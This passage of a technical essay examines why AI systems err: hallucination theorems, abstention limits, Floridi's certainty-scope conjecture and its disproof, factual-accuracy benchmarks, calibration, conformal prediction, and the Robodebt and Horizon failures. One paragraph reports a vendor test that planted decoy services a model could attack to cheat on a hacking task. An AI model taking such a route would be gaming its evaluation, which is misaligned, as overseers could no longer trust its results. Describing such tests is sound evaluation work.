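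The proof assumes that there are at most K true statements, far fewer than the |U| statements that do not appear in the training data. It also assumes that, given the training data, each of these unseen statements is equally likely to be true. Each therefore has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true. If there are a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, this probability is at most one in a million, so any unseen statement the model produces has at least a 99.9999 per cent chance of being false.

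Das and Srivastava also derive that, with the same numbers, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that 99.99 per cent or more of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. More training data does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing unseen statements and true ones remain rare among all unseen statements.

This is far too pessimistic for a model that has learned to add. Such a model can be right about a sum it has never seen, because the sums in its training data make one answer more likely than another. The second assumption excludes this kind of learning, so the theorem applies to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but not to everything new that a model writes.

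Das and Srivastava also tested small models that predict each word from at most six previous words. They trained these on 2,350 customer reviews and compared the share of new outputs with the share that people or language models judged not to be reviews. The two shares were close, but the judges considered only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava leave open whether the relationship holds for modern language models.

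### Avoiding errors by producing less

A model can also avoid errors by keeping to a narrow range of safe outputs. Das and Srivastava summarise a setting studied by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in which a *language* is a set of valid strings. A model receives only valid examples from an unknown language, and nobody tells it when its own outputs are wrong. Gold showed in 1967 that a learner in this position cannot always identify the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that it can still reach a stage at which all the new strings it generates are valid.

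For example, suppose the language contains either all whole numbers, including negative ones, or all those from some lowest value upwards. If the lowest example so far is −5, the model can safely output 17 or 2,000, because every language that fits the examples contains both numbers. The model therefore never has to identify the correct language.

Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) studied models that must also have *breadth*, the ability to produce the full range of valid outputs. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary of this research, for many classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or miss some valid ones. Missing part of the valid range is called *mode collapse*.

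The cautious model in the number example never outputs a number below the lowest one it has received. If the language has no lowest number, the model will always leave out infinitely many valid numbers. A less cautious model might output −1,000, but this is an error if the language's lowest number is −5. More examples cannot show whether the language has a lowest number, because any finite list of them fits both a language without one and a language that starts at the lowest number on the list.

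These theorems concern what a model can achieve in the long run and do not give an error rate at any particular stage. They also assume that the model receives only valid examples. If someone tells it that −6 is invalid, or states where the numbers start, the dilemma in the example disappears. Breadth also matters more for some uses than for others. The office needs only one correct reply to the woman's letter, so its model does not need to be able to produce every other correct reply.

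### How much an abstaining system can guarantee to answer

The abstaining database never errs but answers few questions. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, examines how far anyone could extend such a system's coverage without introducing errors. The system answers yes, no or "I don't know" to each question and always finishes. Only a wrong yes or no counts as a hallucination.

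The argument depends on pairs of sets that mathematicians call *computably inseparable*. In each pair, one set contains questions whose answer is yes and the other contains questions whose answer is no. The sets are computably inseparable if no program that always finishes can output yes for every question in the first set and no for every question in the second, whatever it outputs for other questions.

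In mathematical logic, for example, formal theories of arithmetic with both addition and multiplication can prove some statements, disprove others, and do neither for the rest. The provable and disprovable statements are computably inseparable, so no program that always responds with yes, no or an abstention can answer yes to every provable statement and no to every disprovable one. Any error-free system of this kind must therefore abstain on some statements that the theory can settle.

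A program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof or disproof of every statement that has one. But if a statement has neither, the search never ends, and the program has no general way to determine that it should stop and abstain.

Imamura applies known results to abstention and does not claim a new theorem of computability. The limit holds for neural, rule-based and hybrid systems because the proof depends only on what a system outputs for each input. The proof shows that perfect coverage is impossible in some areas of mathematics, but it cannot be used to predict how often a deployed language model will have to abstain. That depends on how well the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, and researchers have to measure this.

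The limit also does not apply in simpler fields. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is *decidable*, meaning that a program can settle every statement in it correctly, though doing so can take impractically long. Xu and colleagues cite a proof that the necessary time grows at least as fast as 2^(2^(cn)) for statements of length n, where c is a positive constant. The allowance rule is both decidable and quick to apply, since a few comparisons and a little arithmetic settle any completed form.

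## The conjecture that certainty and scope trade off

The theorems on hallucination and abstention each apply to a particular setting, such as arbitrary facts or undecidable mathematics. Floridi, a philosopher at Yale, proposed a single inequality for all AI systems. It formalises engineers' old suspicion that no system can both be proved correct and handle the open-ended variety of the real world. He presented it as a conjecture for others to prove or refute.

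### Certainty, scope and the constant k

Floridi treats a system M as a function f that turns each input x from an input space I into an output from an output space O. Its certainty depends on its worst input:

C(M) = 1 − sup Pr[f(x) ≠ Spec(x)], taken over all x in I.

Spec(x) is the correct output for x, and sup (supremum) means the highest probability of error on any input. If the allowance program gives the right award for every form, its certainty is 1. If a language model is wrong 30 per cent of the time on its hardest question, its certainty is 0.7, even if it answers every other question correctly.

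Scope is S(M) = K(I) + K(O), where K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of how long a description something needs. The conjecture is that

C(M) · S(M) ≤ k

for some constant k between 0 and 1, which is the same for every "sufficiently expressive" system. Floridi does not define that phrase formally, but he means it to exclude trivial devices. Two consequences follow. A system with a certainty of 1 can have a scope of at most k, and any system with a larger scope has some error that no training or engineering can remove.

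The inequality was originally 1 − C(M) · S(M) ≥ k. Floridi credits Alberto Messina with pointing out mistakes in the published formulation, and *Philosophy & Technology* later printed a correction. The two forms make almost the same claim, since the older one limits the product to 1 − k, which is also a constant below 1. But only the newer form leads directly to the two consequences as Floridi states them.

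### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because one line of code can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one record in a million has a program that short. The complexity of a set, such as an input space, is the length of the shortest program that prints a list of its members.

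The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount, because a programmer can run a program from one language in another by putting an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter's length does not depend on what the program prints. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) concludes from this *invariance theorem* that the choice of language makes no essential difference. That is true for large objects, but for small ones the interpreter may be longer than the program.

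No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every object. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a short program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first with a complexity above a million bits. This short program would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. People can still find upper bounds, because an object's complexity is at most the length of any program that prints it. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) describes an approximation that considers only programs within a fixed limit of time and memory. Raising the limit brings the result down towards the true value.

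### The research that Floridi cites in support

Floridi draws on four bodies of research. Each describes a real cost of breadth, but none implies his inequality.

In 1987 Brachman and Levesque described a trade-off in symbolic AI between how much a logical language can express and how quickly a program can reason in it. A more expressive language can slow the program down or keep it from reaching an answer at all, but it does not make it give false answers.

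The *No Free Lunch* theorems of Wolpert and Macready (1997) show that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to exploit. An algorithm can still do better than others on the small share of problems that people care about, so the theorems do not set a minimum error for any of those problems.

Floridi's third ground is the limits of formal verification. According to Rice's theorem, no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This rules out a method that works for all programs, but people can still prove facts about a particular program, as the seL4 researchers did for their kernel. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) proves a related theorem about certifying the future behaviour of autonomous systems. It notes that a certifier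 can still check any fixed number of future steps by simulation, and that the theorem does not cover restricted classes of system or procedures that may abstain.

The last ground, *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, comes from Valiant (1984) and gives an actual price for breadth. Suppose that the correct rule is one of |H| candidates and that a learner picks any candidate that fits all its examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule has an error rate of at most ε if the number of examples is at least

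(ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 2^100 candidates, an error rate of 1 per cent and a δ of 1 per cent, the learner needs about 7,400 examples. With 2^1,000 candidates, it needs about 70,000. Greater breadth therefore requires more data, but enough data can make the error arbitrarily small. This result is weaker than Floridi's claim of an irreducible error, and it concerns average error, whereas his measure of certainty uses the worst case.

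*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves a result closer to the conjecture. Under strict mathematical definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. Floridi does not insist that his inequality is a mathematical law. He writes in a footnote that, if he had to choose, he would probably expect it to persist as an empirical regularity, a pattern that holds in practice without a proof.

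### Immediato's disproof

Immediato (2025) took up the invitation to test the conjecture in *No Universal Hyperbola* and concluded that it is false. The hyperbola in the title is the graph of the limit C · S = k. Kolmogorov complexity has two common versions and Floridi does not specify which he means, so Immediato gives a separate argument for each.

The *prefix* version allows only programming languages in which no complete program is the beginning of another. Telephone numbers work this way. If 112 is a complete number, no other number can start with 112, so the network can connect the call after three digits. An empty program would be the beginning of every other program, so a language that allowed it could contain no other program. Every program in a useful language therefore has at least one bit, so K(I) and K(O) are each at least 1, and S is at least 2.

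For a perfect system, C is 1 and the product C · S is at least 2, which is above k. A correct allowance program therefore violates the bound, as does a calculator for single-digit sums. Any system with a certainty of one half or more also violates it, because its product is at least 1. The inequality was supposed to allow certainty in narrow systems, but this version rules it out for every system. A limit below one bit is also far too fine for the measure, because changing the programming language can alter a complexity by hundreds of bits.

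A larger constant, such as 10,000 bits, would avoid this first argument but not the second. The *plain* version of Kolmogorov complexity permits an empty program, so the two-bit minimum disappears. Immediato instead constructs a system that breaks the bound:

1. Choose any finite input space.
2. Choose a finite output space whose complexity is greater than k. One must exist, because there are infinitely many finite sets but only finitely many programs up to any given length.
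3. Let Spec assign an output to each input in any way at all.
4. Define the system's function f as equal to Spec.

The system never makes an error, so C is 1, and its scope is greater than k. For example, suppose a program has one button that prints a stored record of a million coin tosses. If the specification says that pressing the button should print that record, the program is perfect and its scope is almost certainly close to a million bits. The construction works for a constant of any size because we can always choose a more complex output space in step 2.

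A defender of the conjecture could reply that a program with one button is not "sufficiently expressive". Immediato answers that his argument covers finite systems, however rich, and that a definition excluding them would also exclude the examples that motivated the conjecture. This is persuasive because step 1 allows an input space as large as the set of all messages a language model can accept. He also shows that the inequality still fails if worst-case certainty is replaced with another measure, such as average accuracy, as long as a perfect system scores 1.

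The disproof is a preprint, but it is short and uses only standard facts, so readers who know some mathematics can check it. Floridi does not appear to have published a reply.

### Quantities that nobody can calculate

Immediato, who has worked on automated transport, had objected to the conjecture on practical grounds a few months earlier in *Epistemic Trade-Off* (2025). Because no general method can calculate Kolmogorov complexity, an engineer cannot work out a system's scope or check whether the system satisfies the inequality. Compression programs give estimates, but these vary with the program and the context. He also objected that the conjecture treats certainty and scope as fixed properties of a machine, although both depend on the people who supervise it and on the changing conditions in which it runs.

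The paper went too far in claiming that nobody could prove or disprove the inequality. Immediato's own disproof shows that people can establish facts about a quantity they cannot calculate, such as that it is at least two bits or has no upper limit. But the practical objection still holds, since an office choosing between two systems could not use S to compare them.

### What the definitions measure

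The definitions have further problems that neither Floridi nor Immediato raises. The first is that a very broad space can have a very short description. The set of all strings of up to a million characters has more members than anyone could ever list, yet a program of a few hundred bits would print them all, given enough time. A program that accepts only 5,000 case codes, each made of six random letters, has an input space with a complexity of about 87,000 bits, because the shortest description has to include the codes themselves. By Floridi's measure, this lookup program has a wider input space than a chatbot that accepts any text.

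Floridi's definition covers the whole input space, which for a chatbot includes gibberish. He could reply that only meaningful messages are relevant, and that the set of these is much harder to describe than the set of all strings, but this would narrow his definition.

Counting the possible inputs would not fix the measure. A calculator for single-digit sums has 100 possible inputs and one for numbers of up to a million digits has about 10^2,000,000, but the method children learn for adding long numbers is correct for all of them. The difficulty of a task depends on how inputs relate to correct outputs, and neither K(I) nor K(O) describes that relation. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) accounts for it by defining task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given performance on a task. By this measure, long addition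 is simple and answering letters about benefits is probably not. However, task complexity also cannot be calculated in general.

A different problem with certainty, C, is that models with very different error rates can have the same value. Consider two language models, one wrong on 1 per cent of applicants' letters and the other on 40 per cent. If each has a prompt that it always answers wrongly, both have a certainty of 0, even though an office would obviously prefer the first. C would also stay at 0 if developers reduced the second model's errors from 40 per cent to 1 per cent but did not fix its answer to that prompt.

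A system that always gives the same output for the same input is either always right or always wrong on each input, so C can only be 0 or 1. A single error makes C equal to 0, and the inequality then holds whatever the scope. The gradual trade-off between certainty and scope that Floridi draws as a curve can therefore occur only in systems whose outputs vary by chance.

His definition also requires one correct output for each input. A request for a poem has many good answers, and letting Spec(x) be a set of acceptable outputs would allow for them. This change would not help with the woman's letter in the allowance example, which would still need a decision from the office.

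### What survives the disproof

The perfect system in Immediato's argument exists in the mathematical sense, but nobody has to know how to build it. Suppose officials settled the right reply to every possible letter of 50 tokens. A table of those replies would be a perfect system, but no computer could store it. The disproof therefore refutes the inequality but does not test the observation behind it, which concerns systems people can build and check.

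That observation fits the evidence so far. Researchers have proved a small kernel correct and verified properties of networks with a handful of inputs, but their proofs about image classifiers cover only small changes to single pictures. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) draws a similar distinction, describing the foundation of generative AI as statistical instead of formal.

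Breadth alone does not explain the pattern. Floridi gives Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs, as an example of low scope and high certainty, but people can use it to state and check theorems from most areas of mathematics. CompCert, the C compiler with a correctness proof, likewise accepts an enormous variety of programs. Both take input written in a formal language with an exact definition of correctness, which ordinary letters lack. Shaw argues that people's expectations of software rest partly on unspoken, subjective knowledge that leaves little trace in digital records. If so, the main obstacle to certainty about a letter-reading system may be that nobody can write down its full specification.

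A better conjecture would have to limit the resources available for building or checking a system. Otherwise, Immediato's construction would refute it too, since every finite specification has some function that matches it exactly. The limit could be on training data, computing time or the effort of writing proofs. Some results already have this form, including the bound on errors about facts that appear only once in the training data, and the estimate that verification effort grows with the square of a specification's size.

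The disproof also weakens a policy argument. Floridi suggests that people who propose rules requiring perfect correctness from a system in an open environment are assuming that his conjecture is false or avoidable, and should have to prove it. The inequality is now known to be false, so it cannot justify that requirement. Floridi also recommends that regulators accept and manage a measured risk of error, and that evaluators report a system's coverage and confidence together instead of a single score. Neither recommendation depends on the inequality.

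## Measuring error and trading it against refusals

Nobody can yet prove that a language model will answer applicants' letters correctly. An office that wants to use one has to test it on a sample of letters and estimate how often it will be wrong.

### What a test without errors shows

Suppose the allowance office draws 3,000 letters at random, officers work out the right reply to each, and the model gets every one right. Its true error rate may still be above zero. If the model is wrong on a share p of all letters, the chance of finding no errors in the sample is (1 − p)^3,000. For p = 0.1 per cent, this is 0.999^3,000, or just under 5 per cent, and the chance is even lower for a higher p. The upper bound on the error rate is therefore about 0.1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In general, if a random sample of n cases contains no errors, the bound is about 3/n.

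An error rate of 0.1 per cent would still mean 1,000 wrong decisions in a million. To bring the bound down to one in a million, the office would need about three million cases without an error. If an officer takes ten minutes to check a letter, the first test takes 500 hours and the second 500,000.

The calculation assumes the cases are independent. If a charity wrote the 3,000 letters from 300 templates, changing just the names, the office may have only 300 independent cases, in which case the bound is 1 per cent.

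The cases must also come from the real workload. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a hacking test in which the company planted two decoy services that a model could attack to cheat. Astra never attacked them, but OpenAI cautions that this is limited evidence about other tasks. Even a random sample gives little evidence about small groups. If 1 per cent of applicants hold money for a relative, the sample will contain about 30 of their letters, and 30 letters handled without error give an upper bound of only 9.5 per cent on the error rate for that group.

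Finally, a result no longer applies once the supplier updates the model or the office changes its written instructions, because either change can alter replies that were right before. OpenAI warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch.

### How often the strongest models are wrong

Published tests of factual accuracy use fixed sets of questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents 6,000 questions on subjects including law, health and business. It comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. One question asks which Privy Council case of 2020 dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. The models cannot search for the answer and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Another language model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect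 or not attempted.

The company's "hallucination rate" is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, rather than among all questions. In 2025, GPT-5 answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent, so it gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the remaining 61 per cent, or about 49 per cent of all questions. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

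The table uses these definitions to convert the company's figures into shares of all questions. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 version that dropped questions most models had come to answer correctly, so these rows are not comparable with those above. Some rows do not add to 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Abstained or partly right (%) |
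|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original, November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | original, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | original, April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | version 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | version 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 |

The highest index score on the original questions rose quickly. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 when Jackson and colleagues published the test. Soon afterwards, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first in April 2026, with 33, and GPT-6 Astra first in September, with 44.

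Most of the improvement in Anthropic's models came from more correct answers. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the share of right answers rose by 31 percentage points, while the share of wrong ones fell by only seven. The newer model also abstained less. When it did not give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the older model.

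Gemini 4 Carbon is an exception to this pattern. It answered fewer questions correctly than Claude Fable 5.1 but gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had an even lower hallucination rate, 4 per cent, but its index was outside the top three, so it could not have answered more than about half the questions correctly.

Developers may have trained their models on the published questions. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the average difference in index between public and private questions was only 0.2 points. This suggests that such training has not raised the scores much.

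Developers' own tests also show models giving answers in place of abstentions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score barely changed. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model was right on 60.1 per cent and unsure on 12.9 per cent of 100Q-Hard, an internal Anthropic test of difficult questions. It was therefore wrong on about 27 per cent.

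OpenAI tested Astra on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. It found substantially fewer errors than with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that the absolute rates are much higher than in normal use because the conversations were chosen for their difficulty. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra's hallucination rate fell from 12.2 to 4.2 per cent. That figure can be compared with those from Artificial Analysis only if both count errors in the same way on comparable questions.

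None of these results gives an error rate for the allowance office. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert could answer, and their models had no documents to consult. An office would supply the regulations, which should prevent many memory errors. But its model would also have to interpret letters, which the test does not measure. Pilots in government offices provide more direct evidence.

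### A penalty for wrong answers

The benchmark for factual knowledge subtracts points for wrong answers, but most others do not. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They blame such scoring for models' tendency to guess.

They propose choosing a confidence threshold t and stating it in the instructions. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

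p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t).

The expected score for answering is above zero only if p, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold t. For t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 0.9/0.1, or nine points. If the model is 95 per cent sure, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 points, so it should answer. At 90 per cent the expected score is exactly zero, and at 80 per cent it is 0.80 − 0.20 × 9 = −1, so the model should abstain. An office could choose this threshold if it thought that one wrong reply did as much harm as nine right replies did good.

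The Omniscience Index corresponds to t = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point. Even with this mild penalty, a program that always abstained would have scored zero and come fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025. With a nine-point penalty, Claude Fable 5.1's results on version 1.1 would score about −130 points per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon's about 15. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the instructions did not mention a nine-point penalty and either model might have abstained more if they had.

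Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the instructions for this reason. Stating it would also let an office check whether a model adjusts its caution to the threshold. The office could run the same letters with t set to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and see whether the share of wrong replies among those given stayed below 50, 25 and 10 per cent. Kalai and colleagues do not claim that existing models can make this adjustment.

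### Error, coverage and the limits of calibration

An office can also set the threshold outside the model. It needs a confidence score for each answer, which it could obtain by asking the model the same question ten times and counting how many replies agree. Answers that score below the threshold go to an officer. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors but lowers coverage, the share of questions that the model answers. A graph of error against coverage at every threshold shows how much coverage the office loses for each reduction in error.

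The cost can be high even if the model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions with only two levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| 60 per cent | 500 | 300 | 200 |

If the office accepts every answer, 250 of the 1,000 are wrong. If it accepts only those with 90 per cent confidence, only 50 are wrong, but it also rejects 300 of the 750 right answers. The 60 per cent score is accurate for the 500 rejected answers as a group, but it gives the office no way to pick out the 200 wrong ones. A model that assigned 75 per cent to every answer would be equally well calibrated, but the office could then only accept everything or nothing.

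Reducing errors without discarding many right answers requires scores with *discrimination*, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, illustrated how this differs from calibration with a simulation of 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong. They drew confidence scores for right and wrong answers from two overlapping distributions, chosen to resemble measurements of real models, and then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated. Reducing errors from 25 to 5 per cent of all questions still meant discarding 52 per cent of the right answers.

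For every 1,000 questions, the simulated model gives about 360 right answers and 50 wrong ones and abstains on the other 590. The 50 errors amount to 5 per cent of all questions but about 12 per cent of the 410 answers people would receive. The formulas behind the simulation imply that cutting the second figure to 5 per cent would leave the model answering only about 2 per cent of questions, though such an extreme result depends heavily on the assumed shape of the distributions.

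A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for useless scores and 1 for perfect ones. In the simulation it was 0.71. Yona and colleagues found values of roughly 0.70 to 0.85 in earlier research on factual questions. At 0.85, achieving the same reduction in error would still mean discarding about 28 per cent of right answers, and the loss falls below 5 per cent only at 0.95 or more.

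Several of those measurements come from old models such as GPT-4, and Gemini 4 Carbon does better than the simulation. Both were wrong on about 5 per cent of all questions, but Gemini 4 Carbon was right on 59 per cent and the simulation on 36. The published figures do not show whether Gemini's confidence separates right from wrong answers more sharply or whether it has learned more facts. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may never separate right from wrong answers perfectly. Critics think that models already contain the necessary information and that researchers need better ways to extract it.

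Yona and colleagues suggest keeping some of the discarded answers by having the model give them with a suitable expression of doubt. They define a hallucination as a *confident* error, so a wrong answer presented as uncertain would not count. They want the wording to match how consistently the model gives the same answer when asked repeatedly. Current models do this poorly. On a scale where 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to consistency and 1 means the two match, the leading models score between 0.5 and 0.7.

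Expressions of doubt would help an officer who reads the model's draft, since they could draw attention to the mother's 7,000. They would be less useful in the letter to the applicant, which has to state an amount. They also cannot expose an error that the model makes consistently.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns a model's scores into a guarantee. Instead of one answer, it gives a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Suppose the office wants a model to sort payments from relatives into "counts as savings", "does not count" and "needs more evidence", and wants the right category to be in the set at least 90 per cent of the time. It could proceed as follows:

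1. Officers choose 999 past letters at random, excluding any used to train the model, and decide the right category for each.
2. The model assigns a probability to every category. The office gives each letter a score of 1 minus the probability of its right category, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. The office sorts the 999 scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th as its limit. Suppose this is 0.85.
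4. For a new letter, the set contains every category whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every category with a probability of at least 0.15.

If the model gives the woman's letter probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05, the set contains "counts as savings" and "does not count", so an officer has to decide between them. A letter with probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 gets a set with one category.

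The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new letter comes from the same source as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. In 900 of those places, the score is no higher than the limit, so the set contains the right category. This holds however bad the model is, because poor probabilities raise the limit and enlarge the sets. It also holds whatever the distribution of scores. But it fails if new letters differ systematically from the old ones, for instance because the law has changed.

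The 90 per cent is an average over all letters, so the rate can be much lower for some kinds of letter. If nine-tenths of letters are ordinary and their sets contain the right category 98 per cent of the time, while the sets for the remaining, unusual letters contain it only 18 per cent of the time, the average is 0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 18 = 90 per cent. The guarantee holds, but it is of little use to an applicant with an unusual letter.

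It also does not apply separately to the letters that the office would most like to automate, those with only one category in the set. Suppose that out of 1,000 letters, 800 get a single category and 200 get all three. The sets with all three categories always contain the right one, so all 100 permitted errors could fall among the other 800, and one in eight of the automatic decisions would then be wrong.

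The office can repeat the procedure for separate groups, such as applicants who hold money for relatives, so that the guarantee applies to the average within each group. However, each group needs its own checked letters, and each person belongs to many groups. No finite number of past letters can provide a useful guarantee of this kind for every individual without further assumptions about how similar cases behave.

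Conformal prediction is also easier to apply to a short list of categories than to a letter of reply. For free text, the office would first have to define which replies count as correct and find a way to generate and compare alternatives.

### Statistical assurance and proof

When the set of rules is small, an office can prove facts about every applicant, for example that nobody with savings above 10,000 receives an award. Unlike a statistical bound, the proof stays valid if the mix of applicants changes.

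A statistical bound also allows a program to decide some people's cases wrongly every time. Suppose the program wrongly rejects residents with savings of exactly 10,000, and only one applicant in 100,000 has that amount. The error rate is well within the bound of 0.1 per cent, but the program rejects every one of those applicants and would reject them again if they reapplied. Trying to prove that the program follows the rule would expose the error.

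Even a program that has been proved to meet its specification needs statistical tests, because the specification may misstate the law. Officers who know the law can look for such mistakes by deciding a random sample of cases independently and comparing their awards with the program's.

Random samples can also measure how accurately clerks turn letters into entries on the form. No proof about the program covers this step, because the program can apply its rules perfectly to wrong figures. If the office rechecks 3,000 randomly chosen forms and finds that clerks entered the wrong savings on 30, the estimated error rate for the step is 1 per cent.

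## Failures and safeguards in public services

Two of the most harmful computer failures in government, Australia's Robodebt scheme and the British Post Office's Horizon system, involved programs that people had written by hand. These failures happened even though people who can read and test a program's rules should be able to find and correct its errors early. Two generative chatbots, one in New York City and one in the UK, have also given the public wrong answers.

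### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, which became known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. In August 2022 a later government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, under the former judge Catherine Holmes. The commission heard 115 witnesses over 46 days, according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023), and called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

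People on benefits in Australia reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held a figure for the whole year. The Robodebt system compared the two and issued a debt notice without human oversight if the comparison suggested an overpayment, as The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’* explains. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's banking and insurance regulator.

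An annual figure does not show when someone earned the money, so the scheme used *income averaging*, which spreads the year's income equally over its 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then loses her job and claims benefit for the second half. She earns nothing while on benefit and reports this truthfully. Her income for the year is 13 × 2,000, or 26,000. Averaging assigns her 1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income.

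The hypothetical allowance shows how this creates a debt. It pays 120 a week minus half of any weekly income above 200. An income of 1,000 a fortnight is 500 a week, or 300 above the threshold. Half of that is 150, which is more than 120, so the award falls to zero.

| | Weekly income while claiming | Weekly award due | Total due over 26 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual income | 0 | 120 | 3,120 |
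| Her averaged income | 500 | 0 | 0 |

The office correctly paid her 3,120, but averaging would lead it to demand the full amount back. The method is reliable only for people whose income stays the same all year, and many people claim benefits because their income has changed. It can also miss real overpayments. A claimant whose weekly income alternates between 0 and 400 is due 120 one week and 20 the next, but an average income of 200 would appear to entitle her to 120 every week.

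The scheme was unlawful because entitlement depended on what people earned each fortnight, and a yearly average did not prove that anyone owed money. Recipients who disagreed had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier, to disprove the debt. In her preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable". The inquiry also heard that officials had ignored advice about the scheme's legality, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*.

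Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. AAP reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.

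Critics had publicly attacked the scheme by the end of 2016. The summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that the government persisted until November 2019, when it announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful at about the same time. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Community Legal Centres Australia's response to the report, *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, warned that debt letters still gave little explanation and that some decisions to suspend payments were still automatic.

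Robodebt's error was in its specification, which included averaging, rather than in its programming. A proof that the program met its specification would therefore have succeeded. Testing the woman's case before launch would have revealed the error, and a trace of her case would have shown the division by 26. The rule was simple enough for outsiders to criticise within about 18 months, but they had no power to change it.

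### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

Horizon is an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to the UK's Post Office. Subpostmasters, who run local branches as independent businesses, used it to record sales and cash. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office often required them to make up the difference, and prosecuted many of them for theft or fraud.

About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what happened to them. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, found that senior and some less senior staff "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors, as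 quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"*.

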